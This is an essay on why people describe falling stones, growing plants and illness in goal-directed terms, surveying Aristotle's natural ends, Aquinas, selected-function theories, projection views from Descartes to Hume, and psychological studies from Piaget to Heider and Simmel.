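# Why people describe falling bodies, plants and illness as if they had aims

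## What people mean when they give a stone, a plant or an illness an aim

People often describe natural things in the words they use for their own aims, saying that a stone wants to reach the ground, a plant seeks the light, or the body is trying to throw off an infection. Philosophers call such talk teleological, from the Greek *telos*, a goal or purpose. A teleological explanation accounts for a thing or an event by the end, function or purpose it serves, such as saying that a plant bends in order to catch the light. Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, a history of this kind of reasoning in biology, point out that writers use "teleology" both for such explanations and for the things in the world that seem to invite them.

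"Want", "seek" and "try" are intentional language. They go further than "in order to" because, in their plain sense, they imply a mind that represents an aim. To use them literally of a stone is anthropomorphism, the attribution of human mental states or traits to something that is not human. Whether speakers mean them literally is part of the dispute. The three sentences have the same grammar, but stones, plants and human bodies differ so much that a reading that is absurd for one may be correct for another.

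### Four things the words can claim

Taken literally, each sentence describes a mind that wants a result and acts to bring it about. The science educator Keith Taber defines trying in *What the jet tried to do next…*, a comment on a news item about a jet of water that "tries to become a cylinder". To try is to have a goal in mind and deliberately behave in a way that one believes, or at least hopes, will lead to it. By that standard, Taber thinks, a dolphin that jumps through a hoop may be trying to earn a fish, while a bee that visits flowers is probably not trying to collect nectar.

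A weaker claim is that the thing is undergoing a goal-directed process, one that keeps reaching the same end state even when something disturbs its starting point or path. Such a process doesn't require a mind. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and switches the furnace on or off to close the gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Norbert Wiener and colleagues argued in 1943 that goal-directed behaviour in animals and machines is nothing more than control by this kind of feedback. *Aspects of plant intelligence (ii)* argues that plants are goal-directed too, because a whole flowering plant can regrow from a cutting, a damaged embryo or even a single cell. Such regrowth fits the definition, since very different starting points lead to the same result, but it isn't evidence that the plant wants that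 result.

The speaker may instead mean a selected function, which is the effect that led natural selection to preserve a trait. The heart's selected function is to pump blood. Noses are useful for holding up spectacles, but that is not their function, because natural selection did not preserve them for it. Most philosophers who define functions this way also want the definition to allow for failure, so that a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping and a doctor can call it defective.

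Finally, people may mean only that a thing tends to behave a certain way under given conditions, not that it has an aim. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas (2023) group a thrown object falling to the ground with sugar dispersing in tea and frozen food thawing on a table, and call these processes "terminal". Each runs until it can go no further in that direction, and nothing about the end state attracts the change or counts as success. They contrast these with "target-directed" processes, which do work to maintain some internal value that the surroundings would otherwise change.

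The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, in *Changing ideologies*, an interview recorded in 1997, sorted the uses of "teleological" similarly. He distinguished the dropped stone, whose end point follows from universal laws, from organs such as the heart and eye, which are simply well adapted, and from planned action, such as lions splitting into two groups to surround their prey. His category of goal-directed processes is narrower than the one used here because he required a genetic programme, which a thermostat lacks. He added a fifth use, a drive towards perfection in nature as a whole, which he said does not exist.

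The table sets out what each claim would require of the three running examples.

| Claim | The stone | The plant | The body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish | A mind in the stone represents the ground and prefers to be there | A mind in the plant represents the light as something to reach | A mind represents health as the aim and directs the body's defences towards it |
| Goal-directed process | The stone finds another way down when something blocks its fall | The shoot corrects its growth after someone turns the pot | The body returns to the same healthy state after different disturbances |
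| Selected function | Earlier stones left more descendants because they fell | Plants bend towards light because bending helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce | The defences exist because they helped ancestors to survive infection |
| Mere tendency | Stones fall when nothing holds them up | Shoots usually grow towards light | Bodies usually recover from infections of this kind |

Evidence for one row of the table is not evidence for another. An eye has a function but, as Mayr noted, is not moving towards any end point. A thermostat reaches its set temperature but has no evolutionary history. The example of the body needs particular care, because the patient really does want to get well. In the sentence, however, it is the body that is trying, and the body goes on responding to the infection while the patient is asleep.

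The standard objections to teleology also apply to some claims in the table more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry repeats Mayr's 1988 list, which includes the complaints that teleological notions attribute mind where there is none and make a future outcome cause a present one. The complaint about mind applies only to the wish. None of the claims requires backward causation once someone specifies the mechanism. A person who acts on a wish thinks of the end before acting, a thermostat responds to the present gap in temperature, and natural selection works on what a trait did in the past. The objection about backward causation applies to a speaker who names the end itself as the cause and has no mechanism to offer.

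### What a thing is for, and why it exists

A speaker can say what a thing is for without claiming that this purpose explains why the thing exists. In *Teleology beyond explanation*, Joo, Yousif and Knobe use "mere teleology" for a plain statement of purpose, such as "this hammer is for driving nails", and "teleological explanation" for the claim that the purpose explains the thing, as in "this hammer has a flat end so that it can drive nails". Their example is an out-of-date dictionary that a university department uses as a doorstop. If everyone treats it that way, then holding the door open is arguably what it is now for, but that is not why it was printed.

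The researchers tested whether ordinary people make this distinction by giving 800 adults short stories about objects that a whole town had decided to use differently. In one story, a manufacturer made metal tubes as drinking straws, and the townspeople later agreed that the tubes should serve only as wind chimes. Each participant rated one statement on a scale from 0 to 7. Participants who judged why the objects were the way they were rated the original purpose higher, at an average of 4.92 against 3.09 for the new one. Participants who judged what the objects were for rated the new purpose higher, at 4.36 against 3.88 for the original. In follow-up experiments, ratings of what an object was for rose when people actually used it that way, when the community agreed on the use, and when the object did the job well.

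The gap on the explanation question is large. The reversal on the purpose question is much smaller, and the answers there tended to bunch into high and low groups, so Joo and colleagues leave open the possibility that "is for" has two meanings. They also tested only manufactured objects, so their extension to nature is reasonable but untested. Someone who says that a mountain is for grazing goats may be reporting what herders do there, whereas the claim that the mountain exists so that goats can graze on it requires an account of how grazing could have produced a mountain. Collecting statements of the first kind therefore doesn't show that anybody believes in a plan behind the landscape.

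Both claims are true of functions that arose through selection. The heart is for pumping blood, and pumping blood is part of the reason animals have hearts. In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. But one claim can be true without the other. A heron's wings evolved for flying, and herons also use them when they fish. "Its wings are for fishing" might pass as a description of use, but it would be wrong as an explanation of why herons have wings.

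### Whose purpose it is

A purpose can belong to the thing itself or to someone who made or uses the thing. Historians call these "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" teleology. A hammer's purpose of driving nails belongs to the people who make and use it. If a plant grows towards the light for a purpose, that purpose is the plant's own, and no gardener has to intend it. Dresow and Love trace this division to Plato, whose *Timaeus* describes a divine craftsman who imposes order on the world from outside, and to Aristotle, who placed the purposes of living things within them.

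A person can believe that a stone's fall may serve a purpose without believing that the stone has an aim of its own. Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century natural philosopher, wanted to get rid of Aristotle's inner ends and regarded the universe as a mechanism, but he also believed that God had chosen its laws of motion to suit divine purposes.

A thermostat's process is goal-directed, but the householder chooses the temperature, so finding a goal-directed process does not settle whose goal it is. Deacon and García-Valdecasas think living things are different. In their model, linked processes inside an organism maintain the conditions that each of them needs, so the organism has a target that no outsider set.

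Selected functions are harder to classify as intrinsic or extrinsic. Natural selection has no designer, which counts against calling them extrinsic, but the explanation lies in the history of a plant's ancestors, not in any aim of the individual plant. Scholars therefore disagree. Dresow and Love call Darwin's teleology a "sanitized" extrinsic kind. The Stanford entry reports general agreement that Darwin removed external purpose from evolutionary biology, but continuing disagreement over whether his own explanations are teleological.

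### Herschel's heavy bodies

Physicists use goal words too. In his 1830 introduction to scientific method, the *Preliminary Discourse on the Study of Natural Philosophy*, the English astronomer John Herschel wrote that heavy bodies "tend to, or endeavour to reach, the earth", and that it takes force to counteract "this endeavour". Taber's *heavy bodies endeavour to reach the earth* presents the sentence as a historical example of anthropomorphic science writing.

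Herschel used "tend" and "endeavour" as if they were interchangeable, although "endeavour", in its plain sense, implies a wish and "tend" does not. He was arguing that gravity is a real cause whose laws people can discover from observation. The physics would be the same without the word "endeavour", which suggests that it was a turn of phrase.

Elsewhere in the book, though, Herschel traced the idea of force to a feeling of effort. When we press our hands hard together, nothing moves, yet we are aware of an effort in which the mind is the agent and the will is the cause. He thought that a person confined from infancy and unable to move a limb would get a complete idea of force from this feeling alone. If he was right, the word "endeavour" may reflect the concept's origin in that feeling. The sentence about heavy bodies is compatible with either reading, so Herschel's choice of verb doesn't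 show what he believed about stones.

### Four views, and the questions that divide them

There are four main views of why people talk like this. The first is that natural things really have ends, as Aristotle held even of a falling stone, so the words can be true. The second, the projection view, is that people know wanting and effort from their own experience and read them into things that have neither. The third is that people explain things by purpose by default, a habit the psychologist Deborah Kelemen calls promiscuous teleology. The fourth is that the words are shorthand for an ordinary causal account and show no belief in aims.

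Some of these views are compatible because they answer different questions. A survey of speakers cannot settle whether a stone, a plant or a body has an aim. That requires evidence about the thing itself, such as whether it reaches the same result by another route when someone blocks the usual one. Even if people say purely out of mental habit that plants seek the light, plant growth might still be goal-directed.

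Whether the speaker believes that the thing has an aim is a separate question, on which the shorthand view conflicts with the projection and default views. A physicist who can restate "endeavour" as a law of force gives little sign of believing in endeavours. Someone who has no other account to give may actually hold the belief. Between the two are people who would reject the belief on reflection but still rely on it when they are not thinking hard.

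If people do believe that stones, plants or illnesses have aims, the belief may be a default, or they may learn it from parents, scripture or textbooks. Immanuel Kant gave an early answer for living things. In the Stanford entry's summary, he held that humans inevitably understand organisms as if they had purposes, but that the purpose is only apparent and results from our limited faculties. Evidence on whether the belief is a default or learned has to come from people, especially children and adults with different upbringings.

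The last question, whether the language leads to false predictions, can be answered without knowing what anyone believes. Natural philosophers once held that water rises in a suction pump because nature abhors a vacuum. The idea worked until pumps failed to lift water more than about 32 feet. Galileo at first kept the idea and concluded that the abhorrence was only strong enough to hold up that much water. His pupil Torricelli used a column of mercury in a glass tube to trace the effect to the weight of the air, and Pascal then arranged a test on the Puy de Dôme, a mountain in central France. Nature's abhorrence of a vacuum should be the same at the top as at the bottom, so the mercury should have stood at the same height in both places. It stood lower at the top, where less air pressed down on it.

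## The view that natural things really have ends

In *Physics*, his treatise on nature from the fourth century BC, Aristotle argued that natural things have ends of their own and do not need a mind to have them. If he was right, "roots grow down in order to get food" can be literally true of a plant that has no wishes. His case is strongest for plants and animals. He also described falling earth and rising fire as moving to the places where they belong, though he did not think a stone wants anything.

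### Nature as an inner source of change

Aristotle began with the difference between natural things and manufactured ones. Animals, plants and what he called the simple bodies (earth, water, air and fire) each have within them a source of movement and rest. The movement may be from place to place, or it may be growth, shrinkage or a change in quality. A bed has no such source insofar as it is a bed, and if someone drops a wooden bed, it falls because of its material. In an illustration Aristotle borrowed from an earlier thinker, Antiphon, someone buries a bed and the rotting wood sends up a shoot. The shoot would be wood and not another bed, whereas humans produce humans.

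"Nature" in this sense is the inner source that makes a thing of a certain kind behave as it does. Aristotle's claim that nature acts for an end is about things such as acorns and swallows, each with its own nature, and does not require a single planner called Nature.

Aristotle thought that a full explanation may have to answer "why?" in four ways, which English translations call the four causes. The material cause is what a thing consists of, such as the bronze of a statue. The formal cause is the pattern that makes it the kind of thing it is, such as the two-to-one ratio that makes an octave. The efficient cause is whatever starts the change, such as the father of a child. The final cause is what the thing or the change is for. The answer to why a man is walking may be "to be healthy", and Aristotle counted that as a cause too.

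Olesiak (2015) explains in *Necessity and the Physicalist Account in Aristotle's Physics* that the efficient cause produces a change and the final cause is the point where that change properly finishes. The final cause doesn't pull events along from the future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Aristotle's Natural Philosophy* deny any "mysterious pull" and say that final causes operate only where people or animals pursue something or where a natural process is directed at a goal. Only the best stage of a process counts as its end, not whichever comes last, so Aristotle mocked a poet for calling death the end for which a man was born.

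In living things, the formal and final causes often coincide. The mature oak is both the pattern that the acorn's growth follows and the state that completes it. Aristotle accepted that materials behave as they must, but he thought their behaviour was not a full explanation. A saw must be made of iron to cut, but the properties of iron do not explain why anyone has a saw. He compared thinkers who explained everything by materials to someone who says a wall stands because heavy stones naturally sink to the bottom, lighter earth settles above them and wood ends up on top. The wall needs materials that behave in these ways, but it exists to shelter something.

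### Why earth falls and fire rises

Aristotle held that the cosmos has a fixed centre. He called a body heavy if it naturally moves towards that centre and light if it naturally moves away from it. Each element therefore has a natural place, the region it moves to by its own nature. Earth's natural place is the centre and fire's is the outer edge of the region below the heavens, with water and air in between.

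In *On the Heavens*, Aristotle compared a falling body to a patient who recovers. He wrote that asking why earth moves down is like asking why something that can be healed becomes healthy rather than white. A tendency to move down is part of being heavy, just as the capacity to become healthy is part of being healable. He added that a body moving to its own place is moving towards its own form, so on this account a stone on a high shelf has not yet reached its full state.

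Aristotle's explanation by natural place has content, because it says where bodies will go. He imagined someone moving the whole earth to where the moon is, and said that loose fragments of earth would still move to the place where the earth is now, not towards the moved earth. In his physics, bodies fall because of the location and not the pull of a large body. Newton's theory of gravity predicts the opposite. Aristotle's explanation can still look empty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Natural Philosophy* remarks that another part of his theory of change comes uncomfortably close to Molière's joke about a drug that brings on sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

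Aristotle was equally definite that a stone does not move itself. In the eighth book of the *Physics*, he argued that only living things move themselves, and gave several reasons. An animal that can make itself walk can also stop itself, whereas a falling stone cannot. If fire could carry itself upwards, it should also be able to carry itself downwards. And a uniform lump has no distinct part that could move the rest.

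Aristotle named two possible movers of a falling stone, whatever made it heavy and whoever removed its support. Someone who pulls a pillar from under a roof causes the fall only incidentally, because the roof was already disposed to come down. Aristotle compared a heavy body that is held up to a person who knows a science but isn't using it at that moment. That person has nothing more to learn and will use the knowledge as soon as nothing prevents it. He concluded that the stone has within it a source of undergoing motion, but not of causing it.

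Aristotle thought a stone has a tendency to move toward a particular place, and that this place completes the stone. Such a tendency is far from a wish, and the fall is not a goal-directed process either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, his elements cannot get around even simple obstacles. Air in a sealed container stays under water, and a roof keeps pressing on its walls. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call such a fall "terminal" and accept the tendency, but not the claim that the place completes the stone.

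### The argument from regularity

Aristotle's main argument for natural ends is in book 2, chapter 8 of the *Physics*. He first makes a good case for his opponents, who hold that rain does not fall in order to make corn grow. Vapour rises, cools, turns to water and falls, and the corn happens to benefit. If rain spoils a crop on the threshing floor, nobody supposes that it fell for that purpose. In the same way, front teeth might come up sharp and back teeth broad because of how their materials behave, and be useful for biting and grinding only by coincidence. Animals whose parts happened to fit together would survive, and the rest would die out, as the earlier philosopher Empedocles said his "man-faced ox-progeny" did.

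Aristotle's reply runs as follows.

1. Teeth and other natural things come about in the same way always or for the most part.
2. Nothing that happens by chance comes about always or for the most part. People call frequent rain a coincidence in high summer, but not in winter.
3. Teeth and other natural things therefore do not come about by chance.
4. They come about either by chance or for an end.
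5. They therefore come about for an end.
6. Even the opponents agree that these things exist by nature, so there are ends in nature.

Aristotle supported this conclusion by comparing nature to craft. A builder lays foundations for the sake of the walls and raises walls for the sake of the roof. If houses grew by nature, Aristotle argued, they would go through the same stages in the same order, so the earlier stages of natural growth must also be for the sake of the later ones. He compared deformed animals to mistakes in craft, such as a doctor pouring out the wrong dose, and held that they had failed to reach an end, not that they had none.

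Most of Aristotle's examples are living things that do not reason. Swallows make nests and spiders make webs without inquiry or deliberation. Plants, he said, grow leaves to shade their fruit and send their roots down, not up, for nourishment. The example of roots has held up fairly well, since they do take in water and minerals, but the example of leaves has not, since most leaves mainly capture light and make sugars. Still, his mistake about the purpose of leaves does not show that they have none.

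Aristotle thought it absurd to deny that a process has a purpose just because nobody can see an agent deliberating. "Art does not deliberate", he wrote, meaning that skill can work without stopping to think. He argued that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, the wood would become a ship by nature. He said nature is like a doctor who treats himself, and called this the best illustration.

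Aristotle uses the same doctor earlier in the second book to illustrate what nature is not. When a doctor cures himself, his medical skill does not come from being a patient, since most patients are not doctors. An acorn, by contrast, has its source of growth because it is an acorn. The doctor is like the acorn in that what causes the change is in the thing that changes, but he is both doctor and patient only by coincidence. Later physicians had a related idea, the healing power of nature, but Aristotle was using the doctor to explain natural change in general.

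Olesiak argues that Aristotle's opponents, rather than Aristotle, were guilty of anthropomorphism. They assumed that rain could be for something only if it had a desire-like leaning towards one result, which he says models every end on human purpose. A sculptor's end is an idea in the sculptor's mind, and the sculptor could have chosen otherwise, whereas an acorn's end is the mature form that its own development leads to, without any idea or choice.

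### Whether the elements have ends too

Scholars disagree about which natural things have ends in Aristotle's view. *Man from man but not bed from bed* (Scharle, 2015) reports that most think only plants and animals have natural ends, and that elements have none or have them only through their role in living things. Some also read him as saying that lower things exist for higher ones. On that reading, the elements serve plants and animals, and ultimately humans, so rain could fall for the sake of the crops.

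Scharle thinks that water falls for an end of its own in winter rain but not in summer rain. In winter the sun recedes, vapour cools, and water comes down as rain. When the sun returns, the water evaporates, and the cycle begins again. She argues that winter rain has an end because this cycle imitates the circular motion of the heavens, which Aristotle regarded as the most perfect kind of movement. Summer rain comes from a sudden clash of hot and cold and is not part of such a cycle. If only movements that the sun brings about in this way are for an end, a stone that someone knocks off a shelf seems not to fall for one, even though it is moving to its natural place.

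Kinlaw (2008), in *Elemental Teleology and an Interpretation of the Rainfall Example in Physics 2.8*, holds that the only final cause of the elements' movements is reaching their proper places of rest. A falling stone therefore has an end, and so does rain, but the rain's end is not the growth of crops. Dominick (2011), in *Climate and Teleology in Aristotle's Physics II.8*, argues that a particular shower falls of necessity and helps the corn by chance, but that a climate is both regular and beneficial. Since Aristotle says such things are either by chance or for an end, a climate should be for an end. Olesiak thinks rainfall has an end only in a weak sense, if at all. An acorn directs its own growth and needs only suitable conditions, whereas heat, altitude and wind drive the rain from outside, and what the rain does is the sum of what its drops do.

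Aristotle's words support both sides. He listed earth and fire among the things that exist by nature, and in *On the Heavens* he treated a body's place as something like its form, which favours Kinlaw. But to prove that there are ends in nature, he pointed to teeth, nests, webs, leaves and roots. Even on Kinlaw's reading, the stone's end is only a resting place, and nothing in the text suggests that the stone is better off there in the way a plant is better off with water.

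### Aquinas and the archer

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who worked much of Aristotle's physics into Christian thought, said that a stone has a natural appetite. By "appetite" he meant any inclination towards what suits a thing. In his *Summa Theologiae*, animals incline towards what they perceive as good and humans towards what they understand to be good. Natural appetite requires neither perception nor understanding in the thing that has it. It follows from the thing's form, as fire inclines upwards because it is fire.

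The last of Aquinas's five arguments for the existence of God begins much as Aristotle's argument does. Aquinas argued that things without awareness act in the same way always or nearly always and reach what is best, so they do not get there by chance. But he added that a thing without awareness cannot head for an end unless someone with knowledge directs it, as an archer directs an arrow. He concluded that an intelligent being directs all natural things to their ends.

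Aristotle's argument that natural things have ends does not require a designer. He compared nature to a shipbuilding art within the wood itself, which would produce a ship without a shipbuilder. Aquinas added a designer in his commentary on the *Physics*, where he wrote that nature is a divine art that God has placed in things, as if a shipbuilder could give timbers the power to form themselves into a ship.

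Aquinas knew that the arrow is an imperfect comparison. An archer forces a motion on the arrow that its own nature would never produce, whereas in Aquinas's view God gives the stone its nature, so its downward inclination is its own. The stone's purpose is therefore both intrinsic, as an inclination in the stone, and extrinsic, as a plan in the mind of God. Descartes later complained that heaviness of this kind would have to know where the centre of the earth is, but Aquinas had already attributed that knowledge to God, not to the stone.

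### From regularity to purpose

The weakest step in both arguments is the move from "this is not chance" to "this is for an end". Regularity is good evidence of a steady cause. If a die lands on six nine times out of ten, uneven weight is a better explanation than luck. But whether the die is *for* rolling sixes depends on how it became unbalanced. A cheat may have weighted it, or the factory may have left an air bubble on one side, and the rolls would look the same either way.

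Aristotle recognised that some things happen neither by chance nor for an end. Scharle cites Aristotle's account of bile as a by-product of the liver's work. Aristotle thought that the body produces bile by necessity, not by coincidence, but for no purpose, and that there is less of it when the liver is healthier. Bile in fact helps to digest fat, so the example is wrong, but it still shows that he accepted such cases. In his *Metaphysics*, he also said that an eclipse of the moon perhaps has no final cause, even though eclipses are highly regular.

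Scharle answers that the fourth step was meant to cover only things that already look purposeful, as teeth do. The opponent admits that they look purposeful but offers coincidence as the alternative, so if coincidence fails, we can accept that they are purposeful. This makes the argument valid but much weaker, because it doesn't work against anyone who can offer a third explanation for the fit between teeth and food.

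The opponent also has a reply to the first two steps. Suppose that animals with badly arranged teeth were once common and died out. The first step is then false if it covers all of history, because teeth did not always come up in their present order. It is true if it covers only the present day, but then the second step fails, because a lucky arrangement that survived would now be the usual one. Scharle reports that some commentators think Aristotle assumes what he needs to prove. One of them, John Cooper, traces the argument to Aristotle's belief that species are eternal, which rules out any earlier period of failures. Scharle tries to defend the argument by starting from winter rain, which the opponent agrees is not coincidence. She argues that animals that survive and breed show the same sort of regularity, since they go on producing more of their kind. But the opponent explained the rain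 by cooling vapour, and can agree that both rain and breeding are regular without granting that either has an end.

Aristotle did find a real gap in the rival theory. Olesiak points out that luck might explain how a well-arranged animal first appeared, but not why its offspring reliably have the same arrangement. The ancient account did not separate the two questions. Aristotle concluded that something inside the new organism, which comes from its parents, must direct its growth. Genetics has since identified something that does roughly this, without needing the final form as an extra cause.

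Aquinas's version has the same weakness. If physical laws account for the stone's fall, its regularity gives no separate reason to think that an intelligence directs it. A believer can still say, as Boyle did, that God chose the laws, but no observation of falling stones would show whether anyone did.

### Selected functions

Natural selection is the third explanation that Aristotle's opponent lacked. Variations arise regardless of whether they will help, and the helpful ones spread because organisms inherit them. The philosophers Larry Wright and Karen Neander used natural selection to defend the idea that hearts and leaves really are for something. They keep part of Aristotle's conclusion but base it on a developed version of the account he rejected.

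Wright's formula, that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, doesn't require natural selection, so it counts too many effects as functions. The philosopher Mark Bedau gives the example of a stick that floats down a stream and creates backwash that pins it against a rock. The backwash explains why the stick stays there, so the formula makes creating backwash the stick's function, but nobody thinks it is.

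In papers published in 1991, Neander closed this gap by tying functions explicitly to selection. The stick has no ancestors that outbred others by making backwash, so making backwash isn't its function. Hearts have the function of moving blood because this helped ancestral animals do better, whereas the thumping noise their hearts made did not. On this theory, leaves are for capturing light, and any shade they cast on fruit is usually a side effect. But Aristotle would have been right about a plant that shades its fruit because this helped its ancestors leave more seed. The theory also allows for his idea of failure, because a deformed heart still gets its function from what earlier hearts did.

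One objection to Neander's theory is that people knew about functions long before they knew about selection. In 1628, more than two centuries before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, William Harvey worked out that the heart drives the circulation. Neander replied that she was defining the notion modern biologists use, not the one Harvey had in mind. Christopher Boorse raised a harder case by supposing that lions turned out to have sprung into existence with no evolutionary history. Their hearts would pump as they do now, and it seems natural to say that they were for pumping, but Neander's theory implies that they would have no function, at least at first. Philosophers who find this unacceptable usually define a part's function by what it currently contributes to the organism, but they then have to explain separately why the part is there.

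Selected functions do not depend on regularity, the starting point of Aristotle's argument. The philosopher Ruth Millikan pointed out that fertilising an egg is a function of sperm, although very few sperm ever do it. Sperm exist today because a few in the past succeeded. Dropped stones reach the ground almost every time, but this is not a selected function, since the falling of earlier stones does not explain why stones exist.

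## The view that people project their own minds onto things

According to the projection view, people describe a stone as having aims because they read their own experience of wanting into it. Philosophers developed this view in the seventeenth century, when many of them had given up Aristotle's idea that natural things have purposes and had to explain why it had seemed obvious for so long.

### Descartes on heaviness

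In 1641, René Descartes answered critics who doubted that the mind is distinct from the body. In his reply to the sixth set of objections, published in *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, he said that he had formed many of his opinions about physical things in infancy, when he could not yet tell thought and matter apart. One of them was his idea of heaviness, which he later realised he had modelled on a mind.

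Descartes had thought of heaviness as a thing in its own right that happened to be in a body. He had also thought that it was present throughout the body yet could act with its full force at one point, since a body on a rope pulls as if all its heaviness were where the rope is tied. For him, the clearest sign that he had modelled heaviness on the mind was that he had imagined it carrying bodies to the earth's centre "as if it had some knowledge of the centre".

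1. Heaviness, as he had imagined it, carries a stone towards one particular place.
2. Nothing can head for a place without knowing where it is.
3. Only a mind can know anything.
4. A stone has no mind.
5. The idea that something in the stone carries it to the centre must therefore come from the idea of a mind.

Descartes states the second and third steps explicitly. The fourth follows from his theory that a body has only size, shape and motion. He was rejecting the view that university philosophers had built on Aristotle's natural places, in which heaviness was an "internal, goal-oriented property" (Slowik 2016, *Gravity*). He replaced it with a mechanical theory that explained heaviness without a mind, using only matter in motion, but this theory was also incorrect. According to Slowik, theories of this kind were dominant by the end of the century and then lost out to Newton's.

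The second step, that only something with a mind can head towards an end, is the weak one. Water poured into a bowl collects at the lowest point without knowing where that is, because each part of it runs down the slope beneath it. Aristotle would have rejected the step too, since he thought that spiders and roots act for ends without deliberation. If the step is false, a person can believe that stones head for the centre without drawing on the idea of a mind.

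Descartes's account of where his idea came from is also hard to check. It is an adult's reconstruction of his infancy, and his philosophy depended on a sharp line between mind and body. His teachers had taught him Aristotelian physics, so he may have got the idea that heaviness seeks a goal from them. He now believed that the mind is wholly present in the whole body and wholly present in each part, and that his mistake had been to think of heaviness in the same way.

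### Spinoza and Hume on unknown causes

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza gave a more general account in the appendix to the first part of his *Ethics* (1677). He thought nobody would dispute that people are born ignorant of the causes of things and are aware of wanting what is useful to them. Because people act for ends themselves, he argued, they ask what end an event served and stop asking once they have an answer. If nobody can tell them, they consider what would have led them to cause such an event, and so judge other natures by their own. They also find many useful things that they did not make, such as plants for food and the sun for light, and conclude that someone must have made these for them.

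Spinoza gives the example of a stone that falls from a roof and kills a man. If someone explains the death by saying that the wind was blowing and the man was walking past, believers in purpose will ask why the wind was blowing just then and why the man was there. They will keep asking until the other person gives up and appeals to the will of God, which Spinoza called "the sanctuary of ignorance". The purpose in this example is God's, not the stone's, so Spinoza's account fits the belief that an accident or a disease was *meant* to happen better than it fits the sentence "the stone wants to reach the ground".

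In *The Natural History of Religion* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume described a "universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves". People see faces in the moon and armies in the clouds. They also attribute malice or goodwill to whatever hurts or pleases them, unless experience and reflection correct them. Hume gave fear a larger part than Spinoza did. He thought that health and food depend on causes people cannot see, and that anxious people imagine these causes have thoughts and passions. He said that gamblers and sailors, whose lives depend heavily on chance, are especially superstitious.

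Hume also distinguished figures of speech from beliefs. Readers don't believe a poet who gives feelings to a mountain, but Hume thought they would not enjoy the line unless their imagination already tended to do the same. Some people did, however, believe in river gods. Hume said philosophers also projected feelings onto things when they attributed to matter a horror of a vacuum. Torricelli's and Pascal's experiments with mercury columns refuted that theory.

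Both accounts can be tested. If people project because they are ignorant of causes, they should do it less as they learn more. If they project because they are anxious about what will happen next, they should do it more with unpredictable things. Spinoza and Hume relied on general observation, and psychologists began to collect evidence in the twentieth century.

### Piaget's interviews with children

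The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget used the word "animism" for children's habit of treating lifeless things as alive and conscious. In *The Child's Conception of the World* (1926) he reported interviews in which he asked children whether things such as the sun, a stone or a bicycle know or feel anything. He thought children attribute consciousness first to almost anything, then only to things that move, then only to things that move by themselves, and at about eleven or twelve only to animals.

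In one interview Piaget hung a metal box from a twisted string and let it spin. An eight-year-old explained that the string wanted to unwind and, when Piaget asked, agreed that the string knew it was twisted. The child's idea is almost exactly Descartes's old idea of heaviness, applied to a string instead of a stone. Piaget's explanation, which was also close to Descartes's, was that young children have not yet separated their own minds from the world around them. This isn't strictly projection, because such a child has no separate inner life to transfer to the string.

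Later researchers have been more skeptical of such answers. A question such as "Does the string know?" encourages children to say yes, and Piaget often asked about things whose workings the children could not have known. In 1988 Christine Massey and Rochel Gelman showed three- and four-year-olds photographs of unfamiliar animals, statues, wheeled vehicles and other objects, and asked which could go up and down a hill by themselves. The children mostly answered correctly, including for statues that looked like animals.

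This language does not simply fade with age. *Children's Perception of Animacy* describes an experiment in which children aged five to nine watched geometrical shapes interact and then said what they had seen. The nine-year-olds used significantly more animate phrases than the five-year-olds. Older children tell better stories, so this need not mean that they saw more life in the shapes, but if animism declined steadily with age, we would expect them to use fewer such phrases.

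### Heider and Simmel's film

Experiments with moving shapes go back to Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The shapes were cardboard cut-outs that the experimenters moved slightly between exposures. Three groups of undergraduate women each watched the film twice.

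The 34 women in the first group only had to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living things, mostly people but in two cases birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fought over a woman, and the one who lost the chase at the end was "blinded by rage and frustration". The one woman who wrote about triangles and rectangles still slipped into calling the large triangle "he".

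The experimenters told the second group, of 36, to treat the shapes as people, and then asked about the shapes' personalities. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words such as aggressive, mean or bad-tempered. Half thought the triangles were men fighting over a woman, while others saw a bully, an angry mother or a witch. The third group, of 44, had the same instruction but saw the film in reverse, and their stories varied far more. Only the first group's answers are evidence of what viewers do without prompting, and that group was small and contained only students.

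The door in Heider and Simmel's film helps explain what made a shape look like a person. When a shape opened or closed the door, the door moved as much as the shape did, but it never moved alone, and every viewer took the shape to be moving it. Heider and Simmel suggested that if the door had moved on its own elsewhere in the film and the triangle had not, viewers would have said the door pushed the triangle.

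The women's descriptions don't show that they believed a piece of cardboard could feel rage. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the large triangle "seems to try to get out of the house", and explained that a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow. Their viewers may have chosen such words for the same reason. Experiments that depend on written descriptions can't easily distinguish what people see from the wording they find convenient, and *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many later researchers used the same film.

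### Which movements look purposeful

Even two moving circles can seem to have aims. If a red circle hits a green one and the green one moves off, both look like inert objects. But if the green circle moves away just before the red one arrives, the red circle seems to "want" to catch the green one, which "wants" to run away, according to Scientific American's *Animating Anthropomorphism*. The images are nearly identical, and the main difference is whether contact can explain the movement.

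Some experiments measure behavior as well as words. Fields (2014), in *Motion, identity and the bias toward agency*, describes one in which adults had to track several moving objects while V-shaped figures moved in ways that looked hostile. The impression of hostile intent made them worse at tracking. If they had only been choosing a convenient phrase, their tracking would have had no reason to suffer.

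Infants respond to some of the same cues. Fields also describes an experiment by Gergely Csibra in which infants of six and a half months watched a plain rectangular block go round an obstacle to reach a target. Some saw it take two equally efficient routes, and others saw it take only one. When the block later made an unnecessary detour, only the infants who had seen both routes looked longer, which researchers take as a sign of surprise. Those infants apparently expected the block to head for the target by the shortest way. Even at 18 months, infants don't form this expectation just because an object moves without being pushed.

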